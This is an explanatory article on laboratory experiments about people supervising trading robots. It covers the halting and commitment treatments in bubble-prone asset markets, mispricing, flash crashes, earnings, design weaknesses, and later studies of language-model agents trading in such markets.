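# Human oversight of trading algorithms: what experiments show about people supervising automated trading agents

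## What supervising a trading algorithm involves and how experiments test it

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to buy and sell shares, currencies and other assets. Experimental economists call such a program, which submits orders to a market on a person's behalf, a robot. Robots do much of the trading in modern markets. Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, cite estimates that hedge funds use algorithms in 53 per cent of their trades and that algorithms account for 58 per cent of foreign exchange trading.

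A trading robot usually has a human supervisor, who answers for it and can start, stop or correct it. It is unclear whether this control helps, because a supervisor may notice that a robot is losing money for a reason its programmer never foresaw, but may also panic and stop a sound robot after a run of bad luck. *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) opens by quoting the quantitative trader E.P. Chan, who thinks it is "seldom a good idea to manually override a model". Economists can test such advice in laboratory markets by giving some people control over a robot and withholding it from others.

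### Order books and the robots that use them

Most electronic exchanges run a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can post prices or accept other people's at any time while the market is open. A bid is an offer to buy a unit of an asset at a stated price, and an ask is an offer to sell one. Offers that nobody has accepted yet are called standing orders, and the order book is the list of them. The bid–ask spread is the difference between the highest bid and the lowest ask.

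Suppose that an asset will still pay its holder 5.00 on average before it expires. That sum is its fundamental value. The order book looks like this:

| Bids (offers to buy) | Asks (offers to sell) |
|---|---|
| 4.80 | 5.20 |
| 4.70 | 5.30 |

The spread is 0.40. A trader in a hurry to buy accepts the ask at 5.20 and pays 0.20 more than the asset is worth. That ask then leaves the book, the lowest remaining ask is 5.30, and the spread widens to 0.50. If two people post the same price, the earlier order trades first.

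A maker robot posts standing offers. If it is instructed to buy at 4.90 and sell at 5.10, it adds both prices to the book above and narrows the spread to 0.20. It posts a new offer each time someone accepts one, and it earns 0.20 on every unit it buys and resells. It loses money when the asset's value moves. For example, if good news raises the value to 6.00, the robot keeps selling at 5.10.

A taker robot told to buy at 5.00 or less posts nothing at first. When someone offers a unit at 4.95, the robot buys it immediately. Takers profit from other people's mistakes and outdated offers, so they need someone else to post prices.

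### Forms of control

Supervision begins with choosing a robot. In the software of Asparouhova and colleagues, participants pick a maker or a taker, decide whether it should buy, sell or do both, set its prices and click a start button. The robot then trades until its owner runs out of cash or units. The owner must therefore settle on a plan before seeing how the market will go. This forces her to think ahead, but it also keeps her from learning as trading unfolds, unless she can withdraw the plan.

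A supervisor who halts the robot withdraws it and can then launch a replacement with other prices. Halting ends the robot's good trades along with its bad ones. Trading manually while the robot runs is more selective. If a maker robot keeps selling at 5.10 in a rising market, its supervisor can buy units back by hand, or cancel the robot's standing order and leave the robot running.

Other algorithms produce separate decisions, such as a forecast or a single purchase, so a supervisor may override one decision and let the next one stand. Experimenters compare overridable algorithms, whose decisions take effect unless the person changes them, with locked algorithms, whose decisions the person cannot change. Some algorithms only give advice, and nothing happens until the person acts. In *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), an interview with the Toulouse School of Economics, the economist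 Milo Bianchi describes a robo-advisor of this kind, introduced by a large French asset manager. It recommends investments and sends alerts, which savers may accept, adapt or ignore. The difference matters most when people are not paying attention, because a robot that needs approval for each change leaves the portfolio as it was, while one that is already running keeps trading.

How much a supervisor can foresee depends on the program. A robot with fixed rules may respond to the market in some detail, but the rules themselves stay the same. The maker robot of Corgnet and colleagues is a good example. Its asking price is

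ask = min(*V* + 5, max(*p* − 1, *V* + 1)),

where *V* is the asset's expected value to the robot and *p* is the lowest ask of any rival. With *V* at 50 and no rival, the robot asks for 55. If a rival asks for 54, it undercuts to 53. If the rival asks for 51, it stays at 51, because it never sells without a profit. Anyone who knows the formula can work out the robot's next price.

An adaptive robot changes its own strategy as it trades. De Luca, Szostek, Cliff and colleagues (2011), in *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, describe a simple case, the Zero-Intelligence-Plus algorithm, which adjusts only its profit margin. A seller that must get at least 2.00 for a unit and has a margin of 10 per cent asks for 2.20, then raises or lowers the margin according to which offers succeed. Agents that use reinforcement learning, revising their behaviour according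 to the rewards it brings, can change far more, and their supervisor has to judge a strategy that may not be the one she launched. Most of the robots that people have controlled in experiments follow fixed rules, so the results may not hold for more autonomous agents.

### Why trading records rarely settle the question

Real markets are hard to use for testing whether supervision helps, partly because outsiders cannot see who is running which algorithm. Researchers usually infer the presence of algorithms from the speed of orders or the number of cancellations, and they misclassify some traders. The programs are almost always secret. Taker robots are even harder to find, because a taker leaves no trace in the records if its price condition is never met. Asparouhova and colleagues cite field research in which takers initiated only one in five of the trades that involved robots. In their own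 experiment, up to 40 per cent of the robots that participants launched were takers. The comparison is loose because one figure counts trades and the other counts launches, but it suggests that the records may miss many idle robots.

No one knows what a real share is worth, so it is hard to say whether a supervisor's intervention moved its price in the right direction. In a laboratory, the researcher sets the asset's value. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, gave participants an asset that paid 0, 8, 28 or 60 units of experimental money, each equally likely, after each of 15 rounds. The average payment is 24, so the fundamental value starts at 15 × 24 = 360 and drops by 24 after each round.

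Self-selection is another problem. Bianchi and Marie Brière followed about 18,000 subscribers to the French robo-advisor and 20,000 people who had looked at the service and declined it. The comparison is sensible because both groups were curious about the service, but they still chose differently, perhaps because the subscribers had more time or more interest in their savings, and either could affect returns. Economists sometimes avoid this problem by studying outside events, such as an exchange's move to automated quoting, or bad weather that takes away the fastest traders' advantage. These events change how many robots trade or how fast they are, but not which supervisors can stop them.

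Researchers randomly assign each person to one version of the market, or treatment, so that the groups differ only by chance in skill, patience and appetite for risk. They also record every robot that anyone launches, including those that never trade. Participants normally see only one treatment, because the gap between prices and fundamental value tends to shrink when the same group repeats the same market.

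When a treatment lets people choose whether to launch a robot, comparing treatments measures only the effect of having that option. Comparing users with non-users within that treatment reintroduces self-selection. Traders in the same market also react to each other, so an eight-person session is closer to one independent observation than to eight. Most participants are students, although Corgnet and colleagues point out that price bubbles also appear when finance professionals trade in the same laboratory markets.

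### Earnings, decisions and prices

Giving a supervisor control over a trading algorithm might improve her earnings, the quality of her decisions or the accuracy of market prices, but improving one does not necessarily improve the others.

Supervisors care about earnings, but in many laboratory markets traders compete for a fixed total. Where the asset pays every holder the same, one trader's gain is another's loss, so no form of control can raise average earnings. Earnings also depend on luck. A person who pays 4.80 for an asset with an expected value of 5.00 has decided well, even if the payments turn out low. A researcher who knows the odds can score the decision itself. In a bubble, a trader may even do well on earnings and badly on decisions. Someone who buys that same asset at 8.00 and resells it at 9.00 makes a profit, but pays far more than it is worth and helps keep the price wrong.

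For prices, the usual yardstick is mispricing, the gap between trading prices and fundamental value. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023), in *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, use a standard version, the relative absolute deviation:

RAD = (1 / (*T* × *F̄*)) × Σ |*P*ₜ − *F*ₜ|.

Here *P*ₜ is the average price in period *t*, *F*ₜ the fundamental value in that period, *T* the number of periods and *F̄* the average fundamental value. A score of 0.38 means that prices were off by 38 per cent of the asset's average value. The formula uses the size of each error but not its direction, so periods of overpricing and underpricing do not cancel out.

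Corgnet and colleagues show that trading robots can make prices more accurate without raising human traders' earnings. Eight traders dealt in an asset worth either 20 or 80, and a public announcement partway through trading revealed which. Five of the eight received 10 more per unit than the other three, so every sale from the low-value group to the high-value group created a gain of 10. The largest trader was a person in some markets, a maker robot in others and a taker robot in the rest. Both robots brought prices closer to the asset's true value. Markets with only human traders realised 35 per cent of the possible gains from trade. With the maker robot this rose to 60 per cent, but the robot kept almost all of the increase and the average human trader was no better off. With the taker robot it was 43 per cent, not reliably different from the all-human result, and human traders earned less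 than in markets without a robot because the robot accepted their out-of-date offers immediately after the announcement, before they could withdraw them.

In Asparouhova and colleagues' experiment, people who combined a robot with manual trading earned more, but mispricing stayed as large as in markets without robots.

### Experiments in which researchers ran the robots

For most of the field's history, the people in these experiments traded against robots that belonged to someone else. The work began at IBM with *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001), the first experiment to put people and robots in the same market. Six people traded with six robots, and each robot had a human counterpart with the same private values for the goods. The robots were adaptive. Some used Zero-Intelligence-Plus, and the others used recent trades to estimate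 how likely each price was to be accepted, then chose the price with the highest expected profit.

Over six sessions the robots earned an average surplus of 10,381 and the people 7,358. The robots earned 102.6 per cent of what they would have earned had every trade taken place at the equilibrium price, where supply meets demand, and the people earned 87.6 per cent. A group can exceed 100 per cent only because trades at other prices shift money towards it. Prices also stayed well away from equilibrium, which surprised the researchers because markets of only people and markets of only robots had both converged on it. Six sessions is a small sample, but De Luca and Cliff reproduced the robots' lead ten years later. However, the survey *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders* (Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, 2022) reports later work in which people beat the robots under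 several market structures.

Farjam and Kirchkamp tested whether people trade differently when they think an algorithm might be in the market. They showed all participants a word cloud made from earlier volunteers' ideas of how a trading algorithm would behave. They then told one group that its markets contained only people, and another that an algorithm might be present. None of the markets they compared contained an algorithm. Each group had 72 participants in 12 markets. Bubbles were smaller in the group that thought an algorithm might be present, by 15 to 44 per cent of the average overpricing (95 per cent credible interval). The speed of trading and the size of price jumps did not clearly differ between the groups.

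Angerer and colleagues looked for the same effect and did not find it. They mentioned a possible robot in half of their 16 robot-free sessions, and prices were similar in both halves. The difference may be because they told participants nothing about the robot's strategy, whereas the word cloud gave people some idea of it. The disagreement matters for experiments on supervision because participants who can launch robots also know that they may be trading against other people's robots, and that knowledge alone could change prices.

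Angerer and colleagues mainly studied arbitrage, the riskless profit available when two equivalent claims have different prices. Participants traded two assets, A and B, and B always paid 24 more per period than A. With five payments left, B should therefore cost 120 more than A. If someone offers A at 130 while someone else bids 260 for B, a robot can buy A, sell B and gain 130 in cash. It gives up 120 in later payments, so it makes a profit of 10 whatever happens.

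In 40 sessions with 344 participants, all the robots brought the gap between the two prices closer to its correct size. The average discrepancy was 0.32 without a robot, about 0.18 with a robot that only accepted offers and 0.10 with one that also posted them. Only the robot that posted offers brought the prices themselves closer to fundamental value, mainly for asset B, where mispricing fell from 0.38 to 0.22. It also took the most money from the human traders, 1,220 units on average, or 29 per cent of the value of one trader's starting portfolio.

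Such studies reveal little about supervision because participants had no stake in the robots and no control over them. The experimenters kept the robots' profits, and participants bore none of the losses and could not launch, halt or correct the robots. In some cases participants did not know the robots' rules. Their behaviour shows how people trade against a machine, which helps in judging how robots affect a market, but it cannot show whether a person would choose a suitable robot or stop a bad one in time. When Bao and colleagues surveyed the field, they found only two experiments that let participants choose a robot. One was designed to compare two auction formats. The other was an early version of the study by Asparouhova and colleagues, which was the first to let people run robots while also trading by hand.

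## Starting and stopping robots in a market prone to price bubbles

Asparouhova and colleagues tested whether prices would stay closer to an asset's value if people could run their own trading robots, and whether being able to halt a running robot matters. They recruited 137 participants at the University of Melbourne and Monash University and ran 17 sessions, all but one with eight traders. In four sessions, everyone traded manually. In the other 13, participants could also launch robots, and the rules for halting them varied. The researchers chose a market in which people trading by hand usually produce prices far from the asset's value, so that robots had plenty of room to bring prices closer to it.

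### The bubble market

*Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988) introduced this market. Participants traded an asset that paid a random dividend at the end of each period, usually for 15 periods. Everyone received the same dividend and knew the odds, so nobody had private information and traders had little reason to disagree about the asset's value. Prices still rose far above that value and then crashed in 14 of 22 experiments.

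Smith and colleagues also found a pattern in how the average price moved from one period to the next:

*P*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁ = −E(*d*) + β × (*B*ₜ₋₁ − *O*ₜ₋₁).

Here E(*d*) is the expected dividend, *B* the number of bids, *O* the number of offers to sell, and β a positive number. When bids and offers are equal in number, the price drops by one expected dividend, exactly as the asset's value does. When bids outnumber offers, the price falls by less or rises. Excess bids in one period therefore tend to be followed by higher prices in the next, regardless of the asset's value.

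*A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* covers 33 published articles and 25 working papers on this design. Bubbles still form when traders can sell short or use a futures market. They form even when nobody can resell the asset, which suggests that speculation is not the only cause. Bubbles are smaller when traders have experience, and sometimes when the instructions are very detailed or cash is scarce.

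In the robot experiment, the asset paid a dividend of 0, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.25 experimental dollars each period. Each amount was equally likely, so the average was 0.50. With 15 dividends to come, the asset's fundamental value in the first period was 15 × 0.50 = 7.50. It fell by 0.50 each period, to 3.00 in period 10 and 0.50 in the last, after which the asset was worthless. Half the traders began with 20 units and 100 dollars, and the other half with 12 units and 160 dollars. Both portfolios were worth 250 dollars at fundamental value.

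The traders had plenty of money to fuel a bubble. A group of eight started with 1,040 dollars in cash and 128 units worth 960 dollars in total. As dividends accumulated, the group's cash grew and the units lost value. By the start of period 10, an average group would hold about 1,600 dollars in cash and units worth 384 dollars.

A robot with fixed prices also becomes outdated as the asset's value falls. Suppose someone launches a maker robot in period 1 to buy at 7.40 and sell at 7.60. In period 2 the asset is worth 7.00, so the robot overpays by 0.40 for every unit it buys. An owner who wants her robot to follow the value has to replace it every period.

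### Why losing the stop button might help

Asparouhova and colleagues expected robots to reduce mispricing because people have to plan in order to launch one. Fundamental value is the obvious price to plan around, since the instructions explain it and buying below it or selling above it has a positive expected payoff whatever the other traders do. If most people set their robots to trade this way, the robots will accept any offer far from that value and push the price back towards it. Manual traders know they may meet such robots, so they also have a reason to think about fundamental value.

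By the same reasoning, robots might work better when nobody can stop them. An owner who can't stop her robot loses more from a badly chosen price, so she should choose the price more carefully. But people may also be less willing to use robots they can't stop, and they may choose hastily if a rule forces them to launch one.

The experiment tested this with three robot treatments. In the halting treatment (seven sessions), people could start, halt and replace robots at any time. In the commitment treatment (three sessions), a robot kept running until the end of the period. The penalty treatment (three sessions) kept this rule and added a fine for anyone who did not launch a robot within a time limit.

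The commitment treatment removed only the stop button. Participants could still cancel individual orders that their robot had posted, and they could trade manually against it at any time.

The researchers predicted that mispricing would be lowest under commitment. They expected wide spreads and sudden price jumps in the first few periods of each session, when nobody knows yet which prices other people have given their robots. They expected accurate prices after that.

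### Mispricing with and without robots

The usual price bubble appeared in all four versions of the market. Prices generally began below fundamental value, reached it around period 5, climbed well above it until about period 10 and came back down by the end. The table shows the average errors.

| | Manual only | Halting allowed | Commitment | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
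| Average mispricing, counting underpricing as negative (cents) | 116.7 | 83.5 | 56.9 | 80.6 |
| Absolute mispricing (cents) | 179.0 | 172.1 | 208.6 | 160.7 |
| Absolute mispricing divided by fundamental value | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first row of errors, where robots seem to help and commitment seems to help most, is misleading because underpricing cancels overpricing. If an asset trades 1.00 too low in one period and 2.00 too high in another, the average error is 0.50, but the average size of the error is 1.50. Prices in the robot sessions started further below the value, which pulled the average down. In absolute terms, the commitment sessions had the largest errors. None of the differences between treatments in the table is statistically significant.

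The evidence that robots leave mispricing unchanged is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests when it calls mispricing "equally large" with robots. In a regression that allows for differences between periods, the halting treatment lowered absolute mispricing by 6.9 cents, with a standard error of 18.2. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43 cents, almost a quarter of the mispricing in manual sessions, to a rise of about 29. The interval is probably too narrow, because the regression treats the 255 session-periods as independent observations, although the price in one period depends heavily on the price in the period before. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that robots eliminate bubbles, but it does not rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

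Because the researchers knew the true value, they could also check a method used in field research. Economists who do not know what a share is worth often use variance ratio tests, which compare how much prices vary over long and short intervals. If price changes are unpredictable, their variance should grow in proportion to the length of the interval, and economists take this pattern as a sign of accurate pricing. On the laboratory data, the tests led to the wrong conclusion about mispricing. Studies that use these tests to show that algorithms have made real markets more accurate may have the same problem.

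### Spreads in the early periods

To compare spreads at different price levels, Asparouhova and colleagues divided each spread by the midpoint of the highest bid and the lowest ask. An ask of 5.20 and a bid of 4.80 give a spread of 0.40 / 5.00, or 8 per cent. They averaged these percentages over the last five seconds of each period. Spreads were wider in the robot sessions than in the manual ones up to period 10 (significant at the 1 per cent level).

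The researchers attribute the wider spreads to caution. People who do not know how others will trade may set their maker robots to buy only at very low prices and sell only at very high ones, so the robots compete less with each other. If this is right, spreads should be even wider when people cannot correct a robot, but the spreads in the three robot treatments showed no clear order.

The University of Utah's *Information Percolation in Dark Markets*, an early description of the project, reported that robots seemed to tighten spreads, but that result has since changed. It also reported that bubbles were no less common with robots, and that finding has held up.

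### Flash crashes and surges

A flash crash is a sudden, steep fall in price, like the one in American shares in May 2010. In the laboratory, Asparouhova and colleagues counted a flash crash whenever the percentage fall in price from one trade to the next was more than two standard deviations from the session's average price change. They counted an equally unusual rise as a flash surge.

The threshold therefore rises with the session's volatility, so a jump that counts in a calm session may not count in a volatile one. Every session will also contain some of these events, since about 5 per cent of observations in a normal distribution lie that far from the average. The caption of the paper's chart describes a slightly different measure, with the standard deviation calculated within each period. That would matter for any claim about early periods, because a period in which every price change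 is large would have a higher threshold.

The chart shows many more flash events in robot sessions, particularly in the first period. The University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, which summarizes an earlier stage of the work, went further and described early flash crashes as "absent under manual trading". But the chart plots totals, and there were seven halting sessions and only four manual ones.

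The regression gives a weaker result, with only the penalty treatment having significantly more flash events than manual trading. Flash events were also more common in the first two periods and the last one, whatever the treatment. Asparouhova and colleagues accept that making robots available did not significantly increase flash events, while making them compulsory did. Even that increase may partly reflect the amount of trading, because the penalty sessions had 44.7 trades per period against 33.7 in the manual sessions, which gave them a third more chances for an unusual price change.

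The regression cannot show whether robots cause trouble specifically at the start, because it estimates one effect for each treatment and one for each period but has no term for robots in early periods. The best evidence on that point is a single halting session. Its participants launched 35 robots in the first period, although only five were running at any one time. They halted robots almost immediately and launched others, and the price swung widely while they did so. Launches later settled at 10 to 15 per period. The researchers attribute the swings to the constant replacement of robots, which would make the freedom to halt them part of the problem. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one session, and people may also have replaced their robots because the price was already swinging.

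The software recorded whether a person or a robot placed each order, so the researchers could compare trades in flash events with other trades. The odds that a trade was part of a crash were about two-thirds lower when it involved a manual order. One possible reason is that people look at the current price before they trade, while two robots may trade at prices their owners chose some time ago. But the comparison does not show that people prevented crashes, because they may have held back when prices became unstable and left the robots to trade with each other.

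Manual orders in general made no difference to the odds of a surge, but small manual orders that triggered a trade roughly doubled them. Wide spreads alone could produce this effect. Suppose the last trade took place at 4.80, when a seller accepted the highest bid. If a buyer now accepts the lowest ask at 5.20, the recorded price jumps by 8 per cent although nobody has changed their mind about the asset.

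An older experiment also suggests that people may have an advantage over robots in a crash. Feldman and Friedman (2008), in *Humans, Robots and Market Crashes*, placed human traders in a simulated, bubble-prone market full of robots. The people earned less than the robots overall but more in the periods with the most crashes. They traded manually and did not control the robots, so the experiment provides little evidence about when to halt an algorithm.

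### How often people halted their robots

Participants used robots heavily. Asparouhova and colleagues report that between two-thirds and four-fifths of all trades involved at least one robot, although robots submitted fewer than a quarter of the orders in the halting treatment. The table gives the average activity per period over a whole session.

| | Manual only | Halting allowed | Commitment | Penalty |
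|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 162.2 | 126.9 | 92.9 | 171.0 |
| Orders from robots | – | 28.8 | 22.1 | 66.3 |
| Robots launched | – | 11.2 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| Robots halted | – | 9.4 | – | – |
| Halted and replaced by another robot | – | 1.0 | – | – |
| Trades | 33.7 | 29.5 | 20.3 | 44.7 |

According to the paper's text, participants halted about a third of the robots they launched, but this appears to be a mistake. The authors divide 9.4 halts by 28.8, which is the number of orders that robots submitted. Participants in this treatment launched 11.2 robots per period, so they halted about 84 per cent of them.

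People may have halted their robots often to update prices rather than out of panic. The asset's value fell by 0.50 every period, so a careful owner would have halted her robot regularly to adjust its prices. Eight such owners would produce about eight halts per period, which is not far from 9.4. The low number of replacements fits this explanation less well, because someone who halts a robot to update it should launch another soon afterwards. The paper does not say whether relaunching the same type of robot at a new price counts as a replacement, so it is unclear how many halts were routine.

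Halts were only weakly related to mispricing. When the gap between price and fundamental value grew by 100 per cent of that value, participants halted about 0.66 more robots in the next period. This is a small increase on the average of 9.4, and it was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The number of robots launched in the previous period predicted halts much better. The weak link to mispricing may have arisen because participants noticed that their robots' prices were out of date, or because the rising price led them to stop robots that were correctly selling into the bubble.

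After a period of large mispricing people also launched more taker robots, which do not reveal in advance what their owners would pay.

Participants decided whether to use a robot mostly out of habit. Someone who used a robot in one period was 69 percentage points more likely to use one in the next. Profit or loss in the previous period had no measurable effect on the decision, so participants do not seem to have judged their robots by results. However, this conclusion depends on how the researchers calculated profit. They compared the price of each unit with the dividends it would pay, so someone who bought during a bubble and saw the price rise further would count as having lost money, though she may have felt successful.

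Preventing people from stopping a robot did not clearly discourage them from using one either. They launched fewer robots in the commitment treatment, but partly because they could not halt one and start another within the period. When the researchers controlled for past use, participants were about as likely to run a robot in the commitment treatment as in the halting treatment. In the penalty treatment, participants launched an average of 8.0 robots per period, or one for each of the eight traders, as one would expect if they launched them mainly to avoid the fine.

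### Who earned more

Average earnings could differ between treatments only because of random dividends, but individual earnings ranged from 51 to 413 experimental dollars, with an average of 248. The lowest and highest both came from robot sessions, but inequality was not significantly greater there. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything, was 0.163 with robots and 0.145 without.

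Asparouhova and colleagues then compared people in the same session. Neither the number of robots a person launched nor the share of her trading that robots carried out was significantly correlated with her earnings. In a regression that included both, launching more robots was associated with higher earnings, and a larger robot share with lower earnings. They conclude that robots pay off for people who also trade manually.

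The paper gives these effects as 1.78 cents more for each extra launch and 72 cents less for a rise of 50 percentage points in the robot share. The unit should almost certainly be experimental dollars. The paper's chart of earnings is in dollars, and the regression's standard errors are too small to be in cents. The regression covers 90 people whose earnings typically differed from the average by about 70 dollars. If the table were in cents, the effect of one percentage point would have been measured to within 0.6 cents. That would require the robot share to vary between people by more than a thousand percentage points, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 100%.

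In dollars the effects are large. A difference of 72 is almost 30 per cent of average earnings, and was worth between 7 and 14 Australian dollars in real pay, depending on the session's exchange rate. For a person with *L* launches and a robot share of *s* per cent, the estimated difference from someone who used no robots is

1.78 × *L* − 1.44 × *s*.

By this formula, someone who launches 20 robots during the session and leaves 20 per cent of her orders to them finishes 7 dollars ahead of a manual trader. If she leaves 60 per cent to the same number of robots, she finishes 51 dollars behind. The average participant in the halting treatment launched about 21 robots and left them roughly 23 per cent of her orders, which puts her about 4 dollars ahead, or almost level. The formula therefore gives better results for people who launched many robots and used each sparingly.

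This style of supervision may not have caused the higher earnings, because nobody assigned people to launch many robots or few. Those who understood the asset better may have known when a robot would be useful and may also have traded better by hand, so they would have earned more even without robots. The authors suggest this explanation and cite earlier work in which people with higher cognitive ability earned more in the same kind of market. Causation could also run the other way. A robot cannot trade once its owner runs out of cash or units, so people who were already doing well had more opportunity to keep using robots.

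The regression also explains only about 9 per cent of the variation in earnings, and it leaves out 15 of the 105 people in robot sessions. The paper's text describes the robot share as a share of trades, but its table describes it as a share of orders, and the two differ when many orders never trade. The two measures in the regression show no clear relationship with earnings when used separately and point in opposite directions when used together, so they are a weak basis for advice to traders.

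The experiment cannot show whether halting was profitable, because either everyone in a session had a stop button or nobody did. A better test would give the button to a random half of the traders in each session and compare their earnings with those of the other half. Researchers could also calculate what each halted robot would have earned had it kept running, at least if its trades were too few to change the market price.

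### Weak points in the design

Asparouhova and colleagues report that they assigned participants to treatments at random, but the dates and places of the sessions limit what randomization could have achieved. All four manual sessions took place at Monash in September 2017, and the first four halting sessions at the University of Melbourne between August and October of that year. The other nine robot sessions ran at Monash in 2022 and 2023, after a long interruption during the pandemic, so a student who signed up in 2017 could not have been assigned to the commitment or penalty treatment.

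The procedure also changed between 2017 and the later sessions. In 2017 participants uploaded robots from a folder of ready-made scripts and read their instructions on paper. Later groups used a control panel built into the trading screen and watched a video of the instructions. Trading periods lasted two to five minutes in 2017 and three minutes in all later sessions. Any of these changes could affect prices, so comparing the manual sessions with the commitment sessions mixes the effect of robots with the effects of a different year and different software. The researchers ran only four manual sessions because the bubble in this market is so well documented. Four sessions are reasonable for showing that a bubble occurs, but less so for measuring whether robots make it slightly smaller.

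The best comparison is between the three halting sessions and the three commitment sessions of 2022 and 2023, which shared a university, a trading screen and a set of instructions. But six sessions are too few for a standard rank test to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold. Even if mispricing had been lower in every commitment session than in every halting session, the p-value would have been 0.10, because 2 of the 20 possible arrangements separate the two groups completely, one in each direction.

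The participants were students who had just learned to use the robots. Training took up half of each robot session and covered the mechanics of trading, using assets that lasted a single period, but not how to value an asset with 15 dividends to come. The researchers argue that professionals would use robots even more readily. That may be true, but professionals would not necessarily choose better prices or halt the robots at better moments. Bubbles also appear when professionals trade manually in this market, so experience in finance is unlikely to remove the underlying problem.

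### Replications

Small samples have produced results in this field that did not replicate. *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?* (Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tests behind 17 claims from four prominent studies, using 166 new markets and 1,544 participants. Of the 14 results originally reported as statistically significant, only 3 replicated. None of the claims about emotions, self-control or gender differences in bubbles did. The new tests did confirm that experience reduces bubbles and that cognitive skills explain trading success. The finding about cognitive skills makes it more likely that skill explains the earnings result in the robot experiment.

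No independent team seems to have repeated the robot experiment. Asparouhova and colleagues ran four pilot sessions at the University of Utah in 2014 and describe the results as qualitatively the same, but the software did not then record which orders came from robots. Their most trustworthy finding is that bubbles did not shrink much, since this appeared in the pilots and again in three treatments. The results on flash events and earnings need testing in a larger experiment.

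### Robots that set their own strategy

All the robots in this experiment traded at prices that their owners had typed in or selected. The authors distinguish such programs from software that adjusts its own algorithm to reach a goal, and say they have been studying such self-adjusting software in *For Better or For Worse* (Asparouhova, Cai and colleagues, 2022). The robots in that study respond to changes in how much their owner values another unit, but they follow a fixed rule once the owner has chosen the spread.

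Experiments with language models suggest how more autonomous traders behave in a bubble market, although no human supervises them. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used an asset whose value stays constant. The asset pays a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 with equal probability, or 0.70 on average, and cash earns 5 per cent interest per period, so the asset is worth 0.70 / 0.05 = 14. The experimenter buys it back at that price after 30 periods. The models mostly traded close to 14 and produced only mild bubbles.

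*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), a later study with an asset worth 14, found instead that prices averaged over all the models rose above the fundamental value in the early rounds and later fell back, much as they do in human markets. Trading was heaviest near the peak. Models differed widely, even within one family. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated severe bubbles, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B priced the asset almost exactly right. Both models are now old, so their scores matter less than the size of the gap. When the researchers put different models in the same market, the steadier ones often dampened the bubble, but in some markets mispricing was about as large as with the more bubble-prone model alone. A supervisor who had tested an agent by itself and found it sound could therefore still see it trade at inflated prices in a market with other agents.

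## Trading by hand alongside a robot that cannot make a losing trade

In the bubble market of Asparouhova and colleagues, robots traded at whatever prices their owners had entered, and mispricing stayed large. *For Better or For Worse*, a later paper by Asparouhova, two of those colleagues and new co-authors, studies a robot whose owner never enters a price. The robot calculates what one more unit of an asset is worth to its owner and trades only at a better price. The study tested it on 72 people in six online sessions. Some were University of Utah students, and others came from an online group whose members mostly lived in India.

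### Gains from trade

Participants traded to reduce risk. Each began a round with cash and two risky assets, A and B, but could trade only A. About half started with a lot of A and the rest with little or none. Everyone's score was their cash plus the expected payments from their assets, minus a penalty for risk. The penalty grows faster than the holding, so an extra unit of A is worth less to someone who already has many.

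Suppose a unit is worth 0.26 to one person and 1.14 to another. If the first sells it to the second, the two together are better off by 0.88. Economists call this increase the gains from trade, and the price only determines how the two people split it. In this market, no gains remain once everyone holds the same amount of A, so the researchers could calculate the largest possible total and measure how much of it people achieved.

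Robots can make traders better off on average in this market, unlike in a bubble market, so it is a better test of whether robots help people. Luck also matters less, because the researchers paid people according to the formula instead of drawing random dividends. However, they adjusted the exchange rate so that the average payment was always 15 US dollars per round. Larger gains from trade therefore raised people's scores but not their average pay.

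### How the robot sets its prices

For a person who holds *A* units of the first asset and *B* units of the second, one more unit of A is worth

value = 1 + 0.002 × *B* − 0.004 × *A*.

The 1 is the expected payment from a unit of A. Asset B raises the value because it tends to pay well when A pays badly, so holding both is safer than holding either alone.

For example, a buyer with 5 units of A and 80 of B values another unit of A at 1 + 0.16 − 0.02 = 1.14. She launches a maker robot with a spread of 0.20, which posts a bid half a spread below her value, at 1.04, and an ask half a spread above it, at 1.24. A seller with 225 units of A and 80 of B values a unit of A at 0.26. He launches a taker robot with a spread of 0.10, which sells whenever someone bids at least 0.31. It accepts the bid of 1.04, so the buyer gains 0.10 and the seller gains 0.78.

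The buyer now has 6 units, her value drops to 1.136, and her robot replaces its bid with one at 1.036. Each trade brings the two values 0.008 closer together. After 92 trades the values are too close for the robots to trade again, although another 18 trades would have left both people with the ideal 115 units. Those last trades would add little, because the pair has already realised 97 per cent of the possible gains.

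Every trade the robot makes raises its owner's score, but it can still trade at a bad price. The buyer in the example paid 1.04 for her first unit, while the price that balances supply and demand is 0.70. A wider spread would have got her a better price, but another buyer's robot might have outbid hers.

The owner chose whether and when to launch a robot, whether it was a maker or a taker, and its spread, from 0.02 to 0.50. She could launch only one per round and could not halt or change it, but she could always trade manually beside it. The robot recalculated her value whenever her holdings changed, so it also responded to her manual trades. If she already had 115 units and bought 20 more at 0.75, her value would fall from 0.70 to 0.62, and a maker robot with a spread of 0.20 would start offering units at 0.72. Those sales would undo some of her mistake, though at a loss on the units she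 had bought.

### Larger gains, with two complications

Each session had two rounds of manual trading followed by eight in which participants could also launch a robot. The average participant used one in 82 per cent of those eight rounds, usually launching it within 20 seconds of the start, and 4 per cent of participants never used one. Participants realised 55 per cent of possible gains in the manual rounds and 84 per cent in the rounds where a robot was available.

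About the same number of units changed hands in both kinds of round, roughly 95 per cent of what an ideal reallocation would need. But in the manual rounds, more people both bought and sold A, so many trades moved units around without bringing anyone closer to the right holding. Final prices were also closer to the ideal with robots, missing it by an average of 4.8 cents, compared with 8.9 in the manual rounds. This difference fell just short of significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

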